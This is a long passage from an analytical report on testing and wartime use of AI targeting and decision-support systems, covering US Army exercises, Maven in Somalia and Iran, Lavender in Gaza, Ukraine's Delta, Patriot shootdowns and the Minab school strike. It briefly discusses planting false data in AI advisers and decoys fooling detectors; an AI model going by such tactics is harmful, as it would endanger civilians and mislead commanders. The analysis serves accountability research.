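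The network seems to have held up well. During an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, it routed traffic around the jamming, and the Army had to disable some features to stress it, according to *The US Army jammed its new command-and-control tech*. The Army is developing algorithms that would tell users whether a problem comes from jamming or an ordinary fault. These algorithms would need their own tests, because a false "no jamming" message would encourage the mistake that soldiers made at Ivy Mass.

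About 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 at Project Convergence in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Troops liked its live tracking of friendly units and some of its AI applications. But DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others were still learning to use their tablets, so they kept maps on whiteboards, which also gave them a fallback when the network dropped out.

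Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "ready, but not done". Its next users include I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, but the division's exercises took place in Colorado and California. Their results may not predict how well the equipment and models will work in jungle, in salt air and across long stretches of ocean. The GAO also found that the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by 2032 but lacks a detailed schedule and an estimate of the total cost.

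### How often exercises include an enemy's interference

The Ivy Mass exercise produced hundreds of reports to the chain of command of units overcoming interference, compared with two or three in a typical exercise, according to Feeney (2026) in *Emulating the invisible threat*. Part of the increase came from small devices fitted into vehicles' communications cables, which imitate jamming without disturbing civilian networks. The devices could make such training much more common, because units wouldn't need permission to broadcast real interference.

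Some units have faced jamming for years. About eight to ten brigades a year go to Fort Irwin, the training centre in the Mojave, to fight a regiment that uses real jammers and, more recently, disinformation made with AI. One of its officers says in *'California jammin'* (2026) that the regiment has repeatedly seen visiting units rely too much on technology.

| Exercise | Difficulties in the published accounts | Published results |
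|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon, from 2020 | Changing weather | Staff numbers and speed |
| DASH-2, 2025 | None described | Speed, number of options, share valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Time pressure, weather announced by organisers | Speed, share viable |
| Ivy Mass, May 2026 | Jamming, cyberattacks, imitated GPS interference | Soldiers' reactions, reports of interference |
| Project Convergence, July 2026 | Heat, a live and simulated enemy | Soldiers' opinions, equipment faults |

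Nobody attacked the software in the exercises where plans were scored, and no scores for the AI's advice were published from the exercise where the network was attacked. None of the accounts describes what an AI-DSS recommended after an enemy planted false data in it. Organisers could test this fairly easily by adding a few false reports to a scenario like those in DASH and counting how many plans relied on them.

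Simulation could help, but it also has gaps. At Project Convergence, it was used mainly to add realistic message traffic to the network. Work on simulating more complex network failures was still under way, and the team hoped to have a fuller model of non-physical attacks by the next experiment, according to Borgeson's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (2026).

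Exercises with allies can also reveal differences in how they use AI. Kreps (2025) reports in *AI on the Frontline* that NATO members use AI-enabled systems with different confidence thresholds and rules. If a model is 85 percent confident that a vehicle is a launcher, a country with an 80 percent threshold might strike while an ally with a 90 percent threshold waits for a person to review the image. Kreps suggests giving several units identical data in an exercise and comparing what they do.

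She also warns that exercises can overstate readiness when they lack the stress and surprise of a real opponent. Ukraine, by contrast, has tested its Delta system by sending updates to units while they were fighting, often within days. These trials involve a real opponent, but nobody can repeat the same battle with the old version to see whether the new one is better.

### Why ordinary readiness levels fit AI badly

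The Pentagon has long judged new equipment by *technology readiness levels*, which run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in actual operations. At level 7, a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that this scale suits hardware better than AI because mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways.

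A launcher detector that reached level 7 in the Mojave could still fail in a forest or after retraining. The level also doesn't indicate what data the detector was trained on or whether its users know when to doubt it.

Browne and Bailey would add five requirements. The system should serve its commander's aims within the law and have suitable data, and testing should justify people's confidence in it. Its users should be properly trained, and somebody should be responsible for monitoring the system after every update. These requirements are sensible, but whether a system meets several of them is a matter of judgement, so two officials could reach different verdicts on the same system.

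Confidence is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose testers want to be 95 percent sure that a system fails less than a share *q* of the time in one set of conditions. If it passes every test, the number of independent tests they need is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For a failure rate of 1 percent, that comes to 299 tests without a failure. Covering the 60 combinations of terrain, weather and viewing angle in the earlier launcher example would take 17,940 tests. A computer can run that many labelled pictures through a detector quickly, but no army could hold that many field exercises. Field exercises are better for finding problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as the soldiers' confusion at Ivy Mass.

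### Fewer testers and a gap in the rules

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) leads an independent office that checks whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, expecting to save $300 million a year. By September it had 45. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some dropped out because their testing had finished or the department had cancelled them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

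The GAO found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff told auditors that electronic warfare was one of the areas where they lacked expertise, which is worrying because partial jamming caused so much trouble at Ivy Mass. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

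Restoring the lost posts would not be enough to test AI adequately. DOT&E says the complexity of AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone" and wants to use data from throughout a system's development. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, also called for testing to continue beyond the formal process of buying equipment.

An AI-DSS can also fall outside Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not software that analyses intelligence, suggests targets or ranks plans for a commander. The directive could therefore cover a target-recognition model in a missile but not the same model on an analyst's screen.

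US targeting doctrine still requires staff to identify a target positively, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain a legal review before a strike. But these rules govern only the strike, so staff can follow every step while relying on software that nobody has tested in that region. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target, and records that investigators can check. They also want more money for testing, without which reviewers would have little idea when to be suspicious.

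### The dispute over speed

Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI on 9 January 2026, and the Pentagon released its AI Acceleration Strategy three days later. The strategy requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracts and hiring unless Congress has written them into law. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and told the department to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology. It also named assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and under control, as one of its four pillars.

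There are good reasons to hurry. Permission to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while AI companies update their models every few weeks or months. Soldiers could therefore receive a model several versions old, or keep using spreadsheets that also contain many errors. Hegseth has said the Pentagon means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". An Army official called moving too slowly the biggest risk to national defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*.

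Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The June memorandum ordered standard testing methods but provided no money for assurance and named no office to run it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office had started to improve testing that spring, then lost staff. By August the department had also missed deadlines to set up a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a body to oversee AI, all of which Congress had authorised.

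In written testimony to Congress in May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that the war with Iran was proving the power of AI and that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to bring it to three million users (Stanley 2026). The war did show that the software could operate very fast, but a count of strikes doesn't measure how many targets were correct.

Kane and Chaudhry propose speeding up security approval while keeping a separate check on whether the model does its job. Thirty days could be enough for that check if the Pentagon already had test data, trained evaluators and human scores for comparison, because running a prepared test on a new model may take only hours. Designing the test, labelling thousands of images and recruiting the analysts takes far longer than 30 days. A permanent testing centre would therefore make the 30-day rule much safer. Kane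 and Chaudhry want Congress to fund several such centres, partly outside the Pentagon, that would repeat their tests with every new version of a model.

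## The record of systems used in war

In a war, unlike in an exercise, the enemy is trying to survive and has months or years to learn how. But wars are not controlled experiments. The forces that choose the targets usually also count the mistakes, and most other figures come from software makers, anonymous officials, journalists and monitoring groups, so it matters a great deal who supplied a figure.

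### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, and the news site The Intercept published an analysis of what happened to civilians when Maven reached one war. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, starts from Manson's report that Maven's image recognition models arrived at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. The analysis compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, gives these figures from Airwars:

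| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, or 35 more. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from a higher number of deaths per strike. Maven may also have contributed to the 35, since one of its purposes was to find more targets, but a government that wanted more strikes could have ordered them without it.

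The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), is weaker evidence than it looks. If the underlying share had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also loosened in March 2017, when, according to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Before that, US forces had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The change came nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes about 15 months of strict rules and nine months of looser ones, while the looser rules applied throughout the "after" period. A fairer comparison would leave out the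 15 strict months, although that might leave few earlier strikes to compare. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors.

The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven. Some strikes probably didn't use it, because special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first. Counting those strikes as "after Maven" would make any effect of the software, good or bad, look smaller than it was. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm across enough cases.

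The analysis therefore doesn't show that Maven caused the extra deaths, but it rightly concludes that the figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer. Somalia should have been a fairly easy place to show a benefit, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

The source of the death count matters even more than the choice of dates. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. By the official count, deaths rose from none before Maven to two after, far too few to analyse.

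### Strikes without a record of the software's part

Releasing the secret files might not be enough, because the military may not have recorded what the software did. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's image recognition had helped identify targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car when a strike hit it.

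A Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, says that they have not covered the technology used to choose targets. Maven's logs might still show whether anyone used AI in this strike, but the investigators who assess civilian deaths don't seem to have used them.

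Another case suggests that a detector can work correctly and still contribute to civilian deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Manson's book. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

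In a test of image recognition, this detection would count as a success, because a vehicle was there. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat. A detector with higher recall gives a commander more vehicles to judge, including more civilian ones. Unless the staff also get better at working out who is inside, improving the detector could increase the number of mistaken attacks.

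### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used at least two AI targeting systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposes targets such as buildings, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. According to Airwars, Lavender had at one point marked 37,000 people as possible targets because they seemed to have ties to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

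The best-known error rate for Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and then approved its wide use. If the sample was typical of the whole list, a 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked. That is not an estimate of wrong attacks, because Israel didn't attack everyone on the list.

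The Israeli military rejects this description. It told the magazine that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must independently verify each target.

Much of the disagreement is about that verification. If analysts caught eight in ten of the errors, 740 of the 3,700 would remain. If they only checked that the target was a man, as officers told +972, they would have caught few. The military has not published the share of names that analysts rejected, which would help show which account is closer to the truth. In the Israeli experiments described earlier, soldiers were more cautious about advice from a machine, which somewhat supports the military's account. But approving a few strikes in an experiment is not much like reviewing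 dozens of names a day in a war.

The 10 percent figure also depends on who counts as a Hamas operative. The officers said that when the army broadened the definition, the software began to flag police and civil defence workers. Under a narrower definition, flagging them would be an error. People in Gaza also fled their homes and passed phones to one another, which may have made the patterns Lavender learned before the war less reliable. A sample from the first weeks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy months later.

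The number of civilians killed in Gaza doesn't measure how often AI targeting systems make mistakes. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* contrasts the Israeli army's claim that these systems make strikes more precise with evidence that faster targeting has meant faster killing of civilians, but adds that AI is not the sole cause. Officers told +972 that early in the war, the army permitted strikes on a single junior operative that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. Under such a rule, even a target list with no errors would lead to many civilian deaths.

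### Ukraine, where both sides adapt

Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and observers on one map, which makes it a valuable target for Russia. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that someone had used a hijacked defence ministry email account to send Delta users a false notice about security certificates. Links in the notice led to software that stole files. Even a model that identified tanks perfectly would not protect against this kind of attack, because the attacker deceives the user, not the model.

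In early 2023, the Ukrainian government arranged to host Delta's cloud servers abroad, where Russian missiles couldn't hit them. This protects the data but makes users more dependent on their connections. Many Ukrainian units connect through Starlink, the satellite internet service. When it failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front and units were operating without video feeds. The outage was caused by a fault in Starlink's software, not a Russian attack, but it cut off many sensors at once, as theory predicts when sensors share one link.

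Russian jamming has also made weapons data outdated. In May 2024 the Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that the success rate of the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell had fallen below 10 percent and that Ukraine had stopped using it. The shell is not an AI-DSS, but software that matches weapons to targets relies on such success rates. If the software still used the shell's original accuracy, it would keep recommending a weapon that now usually failed, even when the target's position was correct.

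Russia and Ukraine both use decoys. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and a senior Ukrainian official told the paper that they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone crews had seen the copies and passed on their positions. Decoys can therefore fool people too, so a detector's mistakes with them don't show that human observers would do better. Airwars lists decoys, along with snow and dense foliage, among the things that hinder Maven. Thermal cameras or radar might expose a wooden launcher, but its builders can add a heater or metal reflectors.

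Ukraine's greatest advantage is its supply of recent battlefield footage for training AI. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had collected two million hours of video from over 15,000 drone crews since 2022, and that crews were adding five or six terabytes a day. The defence ministry has said that another system, Avengers, uses AI to spot 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That rate would come to 624,000 a year, so many of the detections must be repeat sightings or mistakes. The ministry's figure only counts detections, and a commander would also need to know the system's precision and recall.

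Fresh video is valuable because it lets developers update models often. Suppose retraining restores a detector's success rate to 80 percent, and Russian countermeasures then reduce it by five points a week. With an update every four weeks, the rate falls to 60 percent before each update and averages 70 percent. With weekly updates, it averages 77.5 percent. Ukraine's habit of updating software during combat makes sense given this difference. But the example assumes that retraining fully restores performance, which it won't if a new decoy looks identical to the real target on every available sensor.

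Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front, which suggests that years of data and frequent updates have not overcome camouflage. The evidence that Ukraine's organisations are resilient is therefore stronger than the evidence that its models are robust. The organisations have moved servers, replaced weapons and kept updating software under attack. A commander of the US XVIII Airborne Corps called the war "our laboratory", but neither Ukraine nor the United States has published a detector's scores before and after a Russian countermeasure.

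### How fast the US chose targets in Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help on the first day, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

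Some claims about Maven's speed are much larger. Officials from the NGA told Manson that image recognition had raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the new war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

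| Figure | Who supplied it | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Washington Post | Targets struck |
| Over 13,000 targets in 38 days | White House | Targets struck |
| 5,000 targets a day | NGA officials, through Manson | Targets the system could process |
| About 2,000 targets by one person in two weeks | Palantir | Targets planned |

The NGA's figures imply a 50-fold gain in total. Sankar's imply that each person became 1,200 to 2,400 times as productive. These claims can't both describe the same work. Sankar's company sells the software, and his comparison probably leaves out people who collected the intelligence, built the databases or reviewed the results.

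The figure of 5,000 is also far above the number of targets US forces hit each day. *Point, click, destroy* reports that language models allow America "to identify and hit" 5,000 a day. At that rate, US forces would have struck 13,000 targets in less than three days. After the first day they averaged about 324 a day. Aircraft, missiles, or the number of targets worth hitting may have limited the pace. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, cites a report that by July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was telling officials that the target list was mostly exhausted, in which case faster processing would not have helped much.

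A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure how long staff had to check each target. In Defense One's account of US planning, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of sites not to strike. Specialists then choose munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander, before planners write the orders. Much of this can happen long before a war starts, so some first-day targets may have had weeks of review. Staff probably had less time to check targets found later. Klare writes that after a strike, the system can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

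### What Claude did inside Maven

Sources disagree about whether the language model chose targets. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which reprints part of a Washington Post report, cites three people familiar with Maven who said that the system, with Claude embedded in it, provided targeting and target priorities in real time. According to The Decoder, the Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Klare similarly writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them.

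A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude did not draw up target lists. This fits Defense One's account of Claude as an add-on. Anthropic had an interest in distancing itself from mistaken strikes, while officials who thought Claude hard to replace had reason to emphasise its importance.

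The accounts may differ mainly in what they count as drawing up a target list. An officer might ask in plain English for every missile battery within 100 kilometres of a port. Claude could turn the request into a database search, and Maven's older software could find the batteries and supply their coordinates. The officer would get a target list after asking Claude for one, although Claude had not selected any of the targets.

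Even a model that only turns an officer's request into a database search could cause errors. If the officer asked for active batteries and the model left out the word "active", the list would include abandoned sites. If it searched under only one of two names for the same missile, some batteries would be missing. Ranking the results gives a model more influence, because staff with time to review 100 of 500 targets will usually start at the top. Investigators would need a log of the officer's request, the model's search and the original database results to tell these errors apart.

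Grok was also involved, alongside Claude. Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, reprinted from the Russian state outlet RT, describes a sworn declaration about Grok by the Pentagon's AI chief. He made it in a lawsuit over the data centres that run Grok, in which the government was arguing that the centres were vital to national security. The headline's claim is therefore weak evidence about what Grok did, and no published account separates Grok's contribution from Claude's.

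### The commanders' case

Cooper said in March 2026 that AI helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders could make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". He has also said that it cut work from hours or days to seconds. Klare reports that US officials see this speed as a combat advantage, because it let the US strike Iranian forces again before they could recover.

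The commanders' best example is a warning system for pilots. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 267 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning that takes that long may concern a missile site the crew has already passed. In three seconds, the aircraft covers less than 700 metres.

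When AI warns pilots of threats, most of the benefit comes from speed, and a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed threat. In a strike on a building, a false identification can kill the people inside. Conley's example is therefore good evidence for using AI to warn pilots, but it doesn't show that AI chose the right buildings to bomb. A full assessment would also count the false warnings and the threats the system missed.

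Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. O'Connor reports that by November Iran was still striking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The early successes and later disappointments are weak evidence about whether Maven worked, because the outcome of a war also depends on strategy and the strength of the forces. Other former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, which could be true even if the data were bad and there was too little checking.

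The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate military ones. Klare notes that The New York Times and other media documented the destruction of civilian facilities, and US forces were probably responsible for the strike on the school at Minab on the first day. One such case disproves the White House's claim but is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, since it is compatible with either 1 or 130 mistaken targets out of 13,000.

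### What a fair comparison would need

Whether AI makes strikes safer depends on what would have happened without it. American forces made terrible mistakes without Maven. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) begins with three: the bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed 42 staff and patients; an attack in 2019 that killed dozens of women and children; and a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians. So a mistaken strike that involved AI doesn't by itself show that people would have done better without it.

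No published figure gives the human error rate. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analysed how thousands of incidents came about. In one, a pilot associated correct information about a threat with the wrong location, where there were civilians and friendly troops. Such a collection is useful for designing software that catches common mistakes. To calculate an error rate from it, researchers would also need to know how many comparable strikes went right, and to investigate those as carefully as the ones that went wrong.

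Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unless armed forces assess the effects of their operations, nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse. He also said that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up those errors. Lawfare similarly blames the Pentagon's way of selecting targets more than the presence of AI. A fair comparison of strikes with and without the software would therefore need similar procedures for both. Otherwise a change in the rules, like the one in Somalia, could look like an effect of AI.

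Such a comparison would also need many strikes. Suppose AI halved the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in seven, the earlier figure for Somalia, to one in fourteen. Researchers would need about 290 strikes with the software and 290 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. The Somali data contain only 217 strikes, so even with complete records of Maven's use there, researchers might have missed a large benefit.

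The Iran campaign was easily big enough to compare strikes with and without Maven, but it may not contain a suitable comparison group. Hudson writes in an opinion article that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. If so, the few strikes without it were probably unusual, and comparing them with the rest could be misleading.

Researchers could test how Maven affects analysts' errors with an uplift study, comparing analysts with and without it on old cases. Both groups would receive the original intelligence for several hundred past strikes, some mistaken and some correct, whose outcomes investigators have since established. The analysts must not know how the strikes turned out, and the models must not have been trained on them. The study would not reproduce the fear and fatigue of war, but it would give an error rate for each group on the same targets.

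## Reconstructions of two failures: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

Investigators reconstruct individual failures step by step to learn how a particular mistake got past everyone, since an error rate shows only how often a staff approves the wrong target. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly jets while using software that followed written rules. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, missiles hit a school while American planners were using Maven. In each case the failure could have come from the model or rules, the data, the links between systems, or the organisation that used them.

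### A Tornado coming in to land

Patriot combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers. The computer uses features such as speed, height and path to sort the objects the radar tracks into categories, including aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Tornado's descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its Board of Inquiry in 2004.

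The board traced the misclassification to Patriot's classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. It thought the criteria should have reflected the much smaller threat from Iraq. But with narrower criteria, a crew facing an unfamiliar missile might get no warning.

The Tornado gave no reply because its IFF equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power. A missing reply is weaker evidence of an enemy than it seems. The Defense Science Board's 2005 summary of Patriot's performance reported about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days of war. If 1 percent of those flights had faulty IFF, about 410 would have given no reply. A missing reply should therefore have counted as "unknown", not as a sign of an enemy.

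The battery was operating without its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with this picture. It also found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

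The crew had followed the self-defence rules of engagement. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. The rules, the IFF fault, the missing links and the training all contributed, and correcting any one of them might have saved the aircraft.

### The F/A-18 and the lesson of the first shootdown

Ten days later, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile.

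Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) explains that after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby to give people more control over firing. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer told the crews to bring their launchers to ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Scharre attributes the false missile track to interference between Patriot radars that were too close together.

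The new safeguard worked only if everyone remembered what the software would do next. It was also better suited to preventing a repeat of the first accident than to preventing the second, because the software had put the two jets in different categories.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot crews for decades, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles, and two were the shootdowns of friendly jets. Mistakes made up 18 percent of engagements, but Patriot shot down only two of the 41,000 coalition flights, or about one in 20,500. At that rate, if testers had flown 1,000 friendly aircraft past a battery, there would have been a 95 percent chance of no shootdown. The real risk near a battery was higher, since many of the flights never came within range.

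In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley puts much of the blame on the organisation. He describes a culture in which crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, partly because of Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the Army did not adequately fix the problem or prepare crews for it. Routine drills gave crews little practice in questioning what the screen showed, so their automation bias came more from training than from personal lapses.

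Automation was justified because ballistic missiles leave crews very little time to discuss a decision, and Patriot did well against the missiles it engaged in 2003. The Defense Science Board recognised that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks. But friendly flights in this war outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and software and training that made sense under heavy attack were a poor match for those conditions.

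### The strike on the school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) reports that munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were highly accurate and guided, and had not gone astray. Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres through the school and the neighbouring military compound, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation republished by The Business Standard. The missiles apparently went where planners had aimed them, so the failure lay in the choice of target.

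Death tolls range from 156 to 182:

- Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths. In April, after DNA tests, the county prosecutor reduced the figure to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child.
- Airwars found the names of at least 157 people who died, including 123 children. Its upper figure is 168.
- A United Nations fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, puts the Lamerd deaths at 22, which leaves about 156 for Minab.
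- Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives at least 175.
- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all. This may mistake the early total of 168 for the number of children.

The figure of about 157 is the best supported because Airwars checked names against independent sources, and the prosecutor and the UN mission reached nearly the same number.

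The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the incident "correlated" with a US strike, but described the school as an active base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Yet an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

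Cooper ordered a fuller investigation, led from outside his command. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the results until after the election on 3 November. On 20 October, Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and that "when it's time to release it, we will" (Rupar (2026)). There is no sign of a release since the vote. The account below therefore relies mostly on satellite images that anyone can check and on statements from anonymous officials that outsiders can't verify.

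### How the building stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images reviewed by NPR show a wall separating it from the base by 2016. According to a Bloomberg investigation published in September and summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the walls and separate entrances seem to have been complete by 2017, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters found that the school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

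An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

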